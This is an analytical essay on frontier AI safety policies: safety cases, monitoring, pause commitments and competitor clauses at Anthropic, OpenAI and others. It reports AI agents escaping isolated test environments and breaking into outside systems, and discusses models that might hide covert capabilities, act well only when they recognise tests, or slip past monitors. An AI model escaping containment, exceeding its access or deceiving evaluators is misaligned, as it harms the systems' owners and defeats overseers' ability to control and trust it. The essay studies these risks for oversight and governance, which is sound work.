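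A good reason to avoid a fixed list of controls is that a control that works today may be useless against next year's attackers, and engineers should be free to replace it. But a required outcome is much harder to verify from outside. Anyone with access could check whether a company reviews its suppliers. Finding out whether criminals could steal the model's weights takes a serious simulated attack, and even if that attack fails, a better one might succeed.

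In February 2026 Anthropic changed most of its requirements to call for arguments instead of outcomes. Its 2025 policy had already done this for automated research, requiring an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic made the wider change mainly because a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. RAND had similarly judged its level 5 impossible to reach at the time and likely to require help from the national security community.

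It makes sense not to promise what nobody can do. An argument can also cover the whole risk, including how one safeguard makes up for the weakness of another. But outsiders no longer have a fixed standard for judging the company's conduct. Under the old policy, if Anthropic's security fell short of the "non-state attackers" standard, a leaked audit could have shown a breach. Under the new one, Anthropic could acknowledge the same weakness and argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. Critics would then have to dispute its judgement, often without the evidence it redacted.

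A company can combine these forms. RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop and also lists measures that would meet it. A policy could do the same and let the company replace any measure if it publishes the reason. Auditors would then have a minimum to check, and the company could still change its measures as technology changes.

### The Hugging Face incident and the stages a policy covers

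A well-written safeguard doesn't help if it applies at the wrong stage. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its models' role days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and that they were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test the cyber risks.

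OpenAI's April 2025 framework partly covered the period before release. At that stage, a "High" model needed security controls and, in cybersecurity, safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Only "Critical" models needed full safeguards during development.

An evaluation may not count as a deployment. The main model in the incident was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A requirement to add safeguards before release would therefore never have applied to it.

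OpenAI's 2025 framework warned that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. Yet Constantin reported that OpenAI had underestimated the abilities of the model that escaped and so was not monitoring it. The safest solution is to base protection during testing on what the model might plausibly be able to do.

Testers need to switch off a model's refusals, but refusals mainly protect against misuse. A company can tighten isolation and monitoring while the refusals are off.

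Concern about internal use predates the July incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) covers a survey of companies on whether outside safety tests were complete before broad internal deployment or only afterwards. Those questions would not have covered the July incident, which happened during testing. A policy therefore has to name training and evaluation as well as internal use.

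### What OpenAI required by November 2026

In August, OpenAI began requiring workload sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing, Infosecurity Magazine reported. It also made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity and adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

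By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring all reinforcement learning and all tests of models that match or exceed GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI tested the monitoring system on a simulation of the July incident and found that it could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened, so the test is weaker evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar kind of escape.

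On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life. The table compares these and related requirements with those the 2025 framework set for a model rated "High" in cybersecurity.

| Stage | April 2025 framework | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Security controls | Training without live internet access; several layers of isolation; monitoring of all frontier-model activity; automatic shutdown if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet |
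| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment, if the use is large-scale | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model; filters against cyber and biological misuse; monitoring of all frontier-model activity |
| Release | Safeguards against misuse | Further safety tests; a published system card; outside testing of the most capable models; investigations of suspicious users after release |

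A model and its safeguards must also pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. In internal use, models can reach the internet, employees' Slack messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI has to rely less on isolation and more on alignment and monitoring.

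*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that research jobs in which models act as agents now need an approved safety case. OpenAI's Control Room system can block further output from such a job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it denies every request.

An incident on 20 September shows why the stopping rule matters. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. The 35-second limit starts only when a person or system gives the instruction, so it wouldn't shorten the time people spend deciding. The automatic shutdown could reduce that delay, at least when monitoring correctly detects internet access.

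These requirements cover the stage at which the July harm arose, and many apply to all frontier models, so they depend less on OpenAI rating a model correctly. But OpenAI announced them in a series of posts, outside the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", but it had not done so by August 2026, when it found that Astra might meet that threshold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. As of early December 2026, the latest Preparedness Framework appears to be the version of 15 April 2025, which has no separate safeguard standard for "Critical" models and says that OpenAI will halt their development until it has specified one.

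## Safety cases and the argument that remaining risk is acceptable

After a company has tested a model and added safeguards, it has to decide whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, is low enough. Test scores don't settle this without an explanation of why the results and safeguards make a catastrophe unlikely. A safety case is that explanation in writing. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of deployment.

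Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people, such as nuclear power and aviation. The operator of a nuclear plant has to persuade a regulator that the plant is safe, and can't just show that it followed a list of rules. Interest in safety cases for AI grew in 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them part of its research agenda, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

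### The parts of a safety case

A complete safety case has six parts. Most of them appear in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for obligations Anthropic expected to face.

- The claim is what the developer wants to establish. Bowman and colleagues claimed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would, acting on their own, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.
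- The scope is the set of systems, uses and dates that the claim covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives it as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, plus future models within specified limits. Anthropic (2025) relied largely on evidence up to 20 August of that year.
- The argument is the series of steps from the evidence to the claim.
- The evidence can include test results, monitoring records, incident reports and expert judgement.
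- The assumptions are what the argument takes for granted, for example that testers brought out the model's full ability or that the filters are switched on.
- The lapse conditions are the changes after which nobody should rely on the case. A much more capable model, a new tool or an incident that contradicts an assumption could each be one.

The conditions under which a safety case lapses matter more for AI than for most machines, because a developer can give a model new tools within months of releasing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes work on AI safety cases for rarely treating them as a way to manage hazards throughout a system's life. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists as an open research question when and how to update a case after deployment.

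A safety case needs more than test results. If a model completed 3 of 40 hacking tasks, for example, the developer also has to explain why those 40 tasks cover the skills an attack requires, and why a model that fails them couldn't cause the same harm in some other way.

Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together, assess the overall level of risk, and give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify it. A Risk Report is therefore much closer to a safety case than a system card is, since a system card doesn't have to reach a conclusion about the total risk.

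### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments into four kinds. Suppose a company uses a model to write its own security software and fears that the model might deliberately plant a hidden flaw.

In an inability argument, the company claims that the model can't write a flaw that reviewers would miss. The company can test this by telling the model to try. If the model fails badly even after testers have worked to draw out its full ability, the company doesn't need to know the model's motives, so this is usually the most convincing argument available.

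Once the model succeeds at the test, the company needs a control argument that code review, monitoring and limited permissions would prevent damage even if the model wrote such a flaw. The company can test this too, by having the model attack the safeguards and counting how often it gets through. The result still doesn't depend on the model's goals, but it does depend on the overseers being good enough to catch the model, which becomes doubtful as the model's skill approaches or passes theirs.

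A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm despite the safeguards but won't. The evidence comes largely from how the model behaves, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may notice evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe.

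Clymer and colleagues reserve deference for AI systems much more powerful than today's. Developers would then rely on credible AI advisers to judge whether a system is safe, but they would first need a trustworthiness argument to show that the advisers are credible.

As models improve, then, developers have to replace the most easily tested arguments with ones that are harder to test. In its policy, Anthropic expects the case against sabotage by misaligned models to rely heavily on capability limits at first, and later to draw on code review, monitoring and evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive. For models that could automate research, the policy calls for very high standards of evidence, because the models might have manipulated that evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* similarly argued in 2024 that rudimentary safety cases were already feasible, but that those for future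 systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs.

### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

The most detailed public example is the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal model, as of 15 July. The concern is that a model with wide access inside an organization could deliberately use that access to make a later catastrophe more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists the eight pathways Anthropic considers, including undermining safety research, planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and escaping to run on outside computers.

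Anthropic calls misalignment "known" if it has reason to think the misalignment exists. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions so narrow that both training and testing miss it. The argument has eight numbered claims, and the right-hand column gives an example of what would undermine each.

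| | Anthropic's claim | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Models can plan or act in ways that monitors can't see |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misconduct that looked like excessive zeal for a task serves some wider aim |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Models behave well only because they recognize tests |
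| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | A rare trigger that no test reproduced, such as a model becoming sure that nobody is testing it |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Harmful actions happen where nobody is monitoring |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Whatever hid the misalignment also hides the harmful actions |
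| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | A ninth pathway |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Someone introduces a flaw for a limited purpose, with much worse results |

Anthropic adds up the risk from three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown but pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. For each, the risk equals the chance that the misalignment exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic uses Claims 7 and 8 to justify leaving everything else out of the sum. thezvi objects that this formula is an accounting identity, true by definition and hard to use because nobody can measure the inputs. The formula still helps show which claims matter most. Known misalignment certainly exists, so the argument there depends on the harm being small and the safeguards working. For pervasive misalignment,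 Anthropic makes no claim that limits the harm, and the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work, so the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely.

Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3, each of which is weaker on its own than the claim. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each suggest that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Its experiments with adversarially designed training and its review of how it trained these models each suggest only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

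Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of pervasive misalignment starts at 20% and each argument divides the odds by three. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that models have strong covert capabilities, which would make all four arguments worthless. The overall chance is then about 2.3% (0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 20%), more than seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

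The failure of Claim 1 would therefore do the most damage to the argument. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. The evidence for Claim 1 is that models did poorly when tested on their ability to reason opaquely, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave. But a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in these tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibilities that models change suddenly as they grow, recognize tests more often than it believes, or have context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find than it expects.

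Claim 5, on mitigation, relies partly on the idea that a model would have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. One of Anthropic's monitors checks a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions from its most common coding tools. If that monitor flagged half of the misconduct in its sample, it would catch a single attempt 12.5% of the time, but at least one of 20 independent attempts about 93% of the time (1 − 0.875²⁰). But the attempts may not be independent. If the monitor can't detect a certain kind of sabotage, 20 attempts of that kind are no easier to catch than one. Anthropic also filters the monitors' alerts to remove false alarms, and thezvi notes that in two cases this filter discarded most of the true positives.

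Anthropic's transcript searches provide some evidence on whether it notices misconduct by its models. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts and that in August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

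These incidents weaken an inference the argument relies on repeatedly, that if Anthropic has seen nothing, nothing happened. They don't suggest a secret plan, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. But if Anthropic could overlook a break-in for seven months when the model wasn't necessarily trying to hide it, a model that was trying might go undetected for longer.

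Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In April, it had already rated the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would need to speed up work on mitigations to keep risks low.

thezvi leans towards "medium", although he agrees that catastrophic harm in the near term is unlikely. It is hard to say who is right, because the ratings have no strict definition. If "low" means 1 in 100,000, many people would accept the risk, and if it means 1 in 100, very few would. A safety case should at least give a rough range, even if the number is mostly a guess, since otherwise nobody can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

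### What METR made of the reports

METR's sharpest criticism was of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. In response, Anthropic planned changes to the public report, and METR (2026) took them into account in an updated review.

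Anthropic had similarly revised a separate report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the 11 February version, Anthropic sent a new one on 3 March, and METR (2026) reviewed that too. Revising a report in response to criticism is good, but it is important to check whether the company found better evidence or only made a more modest claim.

METR's review of the August misalignment argument was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. So they could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but not whether the description was accurate. Anthropic had the right to veto the review. It didn't redact anything, and METR says Anthropic's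 feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter any conclusion.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position as questioning the Risk Report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. These judgements are compatible, since a reviewer can find an argument weak and still believe its conclusion for other reasons, such as a general impression that current models aren't capable enough. But in that case the safety case isn't what makes the reviewer confident, and the confidence may not carry over to the next model.

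When METR examined the August report's section on automated research, it had much better access, including a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, whereas Anthropic had judged that its progress was accelerating but had not yet doubled.

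The threshold is far below what Anthropic most fears, so a model could cross it while the risk stayed low. According to thezvi, the scenario Anthropic considers most relevant to its decisions is an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year, compared with about 81-fold for doubled progress. When Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it was referring to what it expected of future models, so it was not conceding METR's point about the July models.

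### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework provides for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. For levels concerning automated machine-learning research, DeepMind extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployments. The timing is good because the argument has to be ready before the launch. But the framework doesn't require a review if DeepMind concludes that a model is just below the level, where a careful argument would be especially useful.

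Anthropic's Risk Reports don't depend on a model crossing a threshold, but they may come out after the company has started using a model. Anthropic therefore also does a shorter review before internal deployment. thezvi says this review consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders, and that most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. He thinks the main review should come before widespread internal use, because that use may pose the greatest danger.

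In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI favors an even earlier requirement. It believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". It doubts that AI safety cases can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

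The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The investigations are probably the most valuable for a safety case, because a company that investigates an incident properly has to work out which of its assumptions was wrong.

By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among its new processes. It seems unlikely that OpenAI met the nuclear industry's standard in seven weeks, so it is probably using the term for something more basic. Basic documentation is better than none, but it doesn't deserve the credibility that safety cases have earned elsewhere. The safety review at each stage is also looser than it sounds, because OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

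### Objections and replies

The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry report found that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, and that the safety case should have identified the danger but didn't. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for some thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

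Anthropic has had a milder case of this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report during that period, and in August it retroactively changed its February rating in this area from "very low" to "low". Even a careful argument about how well the filters worked would not have revealed that some conversations didn't go through them.

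Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, faces the same objection. thezvi argues that dealing with eight listed pathways is weak evidence about unlisted ones, because Anthropic prepared its answers with those eight in mind. He also points out that the threat model covers intentional harm but not honest mistakes, while much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack was incidental harm, including damage to the company's own training process. These criticisms seem right. Claim 7 is the hardest of the eight claims to support, which is a good reason not to rate the risk "very low" even if the other claims hold.

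Another objection is that the people writing a safety case know which conclusion they want. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to use it, and a long chain of claims gives it many chances to judge the evidence slightly too generously. The usual reply is adversarial review, in which people who gain nothing from the conclusion try to break the argument. The 2025 pilot report came with both an internal review and one by METR, and METR's verdict on the February report shows that a reviewer can reject an argument outright.

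Reviewers can also attack the safeguards. A METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the August report, and Claude raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment. But a reviewer who sees only the report would probably not discover that a filter was off. To find that out, reviewers need access to logs and systems, and enough time to look for things the company didn't mention.

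Critics also say that the evidence about new AI systems is too thin to support a safety case. Aviation has decades of accident records, and engineers understand why wings fail. *Safety cases for frontier AI* accepts that frontier models' opaque workings and open-ended uses make it unusually difficult to predict whether and how they will cause harm. Defenders can reply that the company will decide about the model anyway, and that a written argument at least lets others see which claims lack evidence. This is a good reason to require safety cases, but not to believe their conclusions. A company that can't make a convincing case should treat that failure as evidence about the risk.

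It would help with several of these problems if the company named defeaters in advance, which are observations that would refute a claim, and said what it will do if they occur. For example, Anthropic could promise to withdraw Claim 5 if it discovered a serious incident that its monitoring had missed, and to restrict internal use until it understood why. thezvi asks for something like this on backdoors in code. Anthropic says that mitigation should be possible and that it would invest the necessary resources if required, and he wants an if-then commitment that specifies when it would be required.

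Defeaters work only for failures that somebody has thought of, so they wouldn't have saved the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to encourage their authors to look for dangers instead of setting out to prove that a system is safe. Anthropic's reports already have a suitable name, but all eight claims in the misalignment section are reasons to think the risk is low.

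## Commitments to withhold, delay or pause

When a company can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, its last safeguard is to hold the model back. Companies use the words "pause", "halt" and "delay" for four different promises: not to release a model, not to use it internally, to stop training it, and to withdraw it after release.

### The four promises

| Promise | Who makes it | Exception or gap |
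|---|---|---|
| Not to release | OpenAI (April 2025) won't deploy a model with a "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk; Meta (February 2025) won't release a model at its "high" level until it has reduced the risk | OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival's release |
| Not to use internally | OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model rated "High" in cybersecurity internally on a large scale | Smaller-scale use and testing |
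| Not to continue training | Microsoft (February 2026) "will pause development and deployment" if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk; Meta will stop development at its "critical" level; OpenAI will halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified safeguards for that level | Each company judges its own model and its own safeguards |
| To withdraw after release | Anthropic made this promise in its 2025 policy | Anthropic's current policy doesn't repeat it |

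Each commitment addresses a different danger. Withholding a model from the public doesn't prevent theft or harm inside the company, and a company that stops training may keep using the version it already has.

A promise to withdraw a released model is probably the hardest to keep, because customers have already built products on the model. Withdrawal is impossible if the company has published the weights, since nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards than it had. Anthropic could use temporary measures first, but if those weren't enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one.

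### How firm the promises are

An unconditional promise holds whatever other companies do, while a conditional one applies only if competitors behave in a certain way. Microsoft's promise to pause is unconditional in this sense, although it depends on Microsoft's own rating of the risk.

A statement of intent is weaker than either. At the Nasdaq opening bell on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that safety would determine how fast the company builds and releases its models, and that it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in them (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). He may well have meant it, but Anthropic decides when it is confident, so an outsider could hardly ever show that it had broken the pledge.

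OpenAI's 2025 framework combines a firm promise with a competitor clause. If another developer releases a system with a High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

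Anthropic's current policy promises to delay only in the situations it lists, whereas OpenAI's starts with a promise and lists an exception. When nobody is sure what competitors are doing, OpenAI's promise therefore still applies, but usually none of Anthropic's do.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic now describes this as a commitment to reduce its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. That slightly overstates how strict the old policy was, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government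 for regulation.

Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains the remaining promises to delay in Appendix A. They concern "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** Anthropic has developed such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
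- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own efforts to reduce risk match or exceed theirs.

In a third scenario, a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

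These promises don't cover the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. They also don't cover biological weapons. If a model met the threshold for novel weapons but not the one for automated research, Appendix A would not require a delay, even if Anthropic's protections were inadequate.

Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other cases too. Under the current wording, it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, but it is useful because it shows that Anthropic doesn't regard Appendix A as a complete list of reasons to stop.

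### Anthropic's collective-action argument

A collective-action problem arises when everyone would be better off if all of them showed restraint, but each has a reason not to go first. Anthropic's argument for the change has five premises:

1. The overall risk of catastrophe depends on several developers.
2. What matters to society is that overall risk, not the risk from any one company's models.
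3. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace.
4. The developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
5. This situation has not arisen, but it is likely enough that Anthropic should prepare for it.

Anthropic concludes that it can't commit to the full set of protections unilaterally, so it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, gave *Time* a similar reason. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a commentary blog post, quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

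The first two premises are true, but it doesn't follow that a pause by one company is useless. Suppose three developers each pose an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 3%. If one pauses, the total falls to about 2%, unless the others become more dangerous in response. The pause makes the world less safe only if the risk from each of the other two rises above about 1.5%.

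The argument depends mainly on the third and fourth premises. The other developers might become that much more dangerous if they rushed to win the paused company's customers, or if its research and example had been keeping their risk down. They might instead slow down because they had less competition from that company. There is little evidence either way because no leading developer has paused for long enough to provide it.

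The fourth premise depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stopped for two years might lose its best researchers and its influence over the industry, but it is hard to believe that a six-week pause would do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull the others toward better safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can also do this, though less powerfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi uses this concession to argue that if a company can raise standards from second place, it has less reason to stay in front, where it also speeds up everyone else.

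The fifth premise explains why Anthropic wanted an exception, but not why the exception had to replace the rule. METR's 2023 proposal already had an escape clause for dangerous rivals, and so did version 2. Anthropic could have kept its general promise and required itself to announce publicly when it used the exception. The collective-action argument supports a clause like OpenAI's better than it supports Appendix A.

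### When conditional promises work

Two small games show when a conditional promise can help. In each game, two companies choose whether to pause or proceed. The table gives one company's payoffs, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival pauses | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company proceeds | 3 in the first game, 5 in the second | 2 |

In the first game, the company does best by copying its rival. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 4 and proceeding yields 3. If the rival proceeds, pausing yields 0 and proceeding yields 2. Both companies would prefer that both pause, but each fears being the only one to pause.

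Suppose the company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 4*p* if it pauses and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, if it proceeds, so pausing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A promise such as "we will pause if you do" can help because it reassures the rival, and each company then has a reason to keep its word.

Getting every company to pause is harder when there are more of them. If four rivals are each 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only about 66%. Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can also keep their promises without ever pausing, since each can wait for the other to go first. Tech Trenches similarly objected that an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same was "a pledge that never has to be kept".

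The second game changes only the payoff for proceeding alone, which is now 5, so a company gains by proceeding even when it is sure that its rival will pause. If the rival proceeds, proceeding is still better, by 2 to 0. Both companies therefore proceed and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both paused. A conditional promise doesn't solve this because each company has a reason to break it.

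Enforcement can solve this problem. A penalty worth 2 for proceeding alone would turn the second game back into the first. A penalty of more than 2 for any company that proceeds would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. If the companies play repeatedly, the threat of retaliation might also be enough to make them pause. A company that broke the agreement would gain 1 once and then lose 2 in every later round in which neither paused. The threat only works if rivals can detect the breach and the first company to proceed doesn't gain a lead so large that later rounds no longer matter.

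Real companies don't know their payoffs, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them, which makes proceeding alone less attractive. But automated research makes their situation more like the second game, because an early lead could grow by itself. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that, in its stock-market filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next and may give the company a competitive advantage. If Anthropic is right, conditional promises won't be enough. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers.

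### Marginal risk

Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk one developer's model adds to what other available models already pose. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, refusing that help in a new model may prevent very little harm. This reasoning is sometimes right, and a company that ignored it could put a lot of effort into safeguards that attackers avoid by using another model.

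But every company can make this argument at the same time. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one of them to create a 1% annual chance of catastrophe. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk, because the other four are available. The chance of catastrophe is still 1%, and it would be zero if all five companies withheld their models. Companies that expect their rivals to release soon can even make this argument before anyone has released a model.

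Marginal-risk reasoning also works much better for dangers such as weapon instructions, where one chatbot can substitute for another, than for loss of control. If five companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of their own model, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, and each company adds nearly its full 1%. A rival's carelessness therefore doesn't justify taking this kind of risk.

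Anthropic's policy offers some protection against abuse of the argument that a model adds little to the overall risk. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal risk is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

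These rules make a company's reasoning visible, but they don't limit how much risk it can justify. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival is a limit, although a weak one if the rival has almost no safeguards. A better rule would require a company to consider what would happen if every developer acted on the same argument, a test that all five companies above would fail.

### The case for the change and the case against it

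The best defence of Anthropic is that a company shouldn't make a promise it expects to break. If a rival were about to release a dangerous system and Anthropic believed its own work made the world safer, it would be under great pressure to abandon an unconditional promise to pause. A narrower promise could be more honest. The new policy also requires Risk Reports that cover the total risk, and METR's reviews show that outsiders can use them to challenge the company.

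One critic, thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. That reliance is plausible, since Amodei himself writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. A person who took a job partly because the company had promised to stop can't easily recover the years spent there. Broken promises also make later ones less valuable, including the conditional promises that Anthropic hopes competitors will trust.

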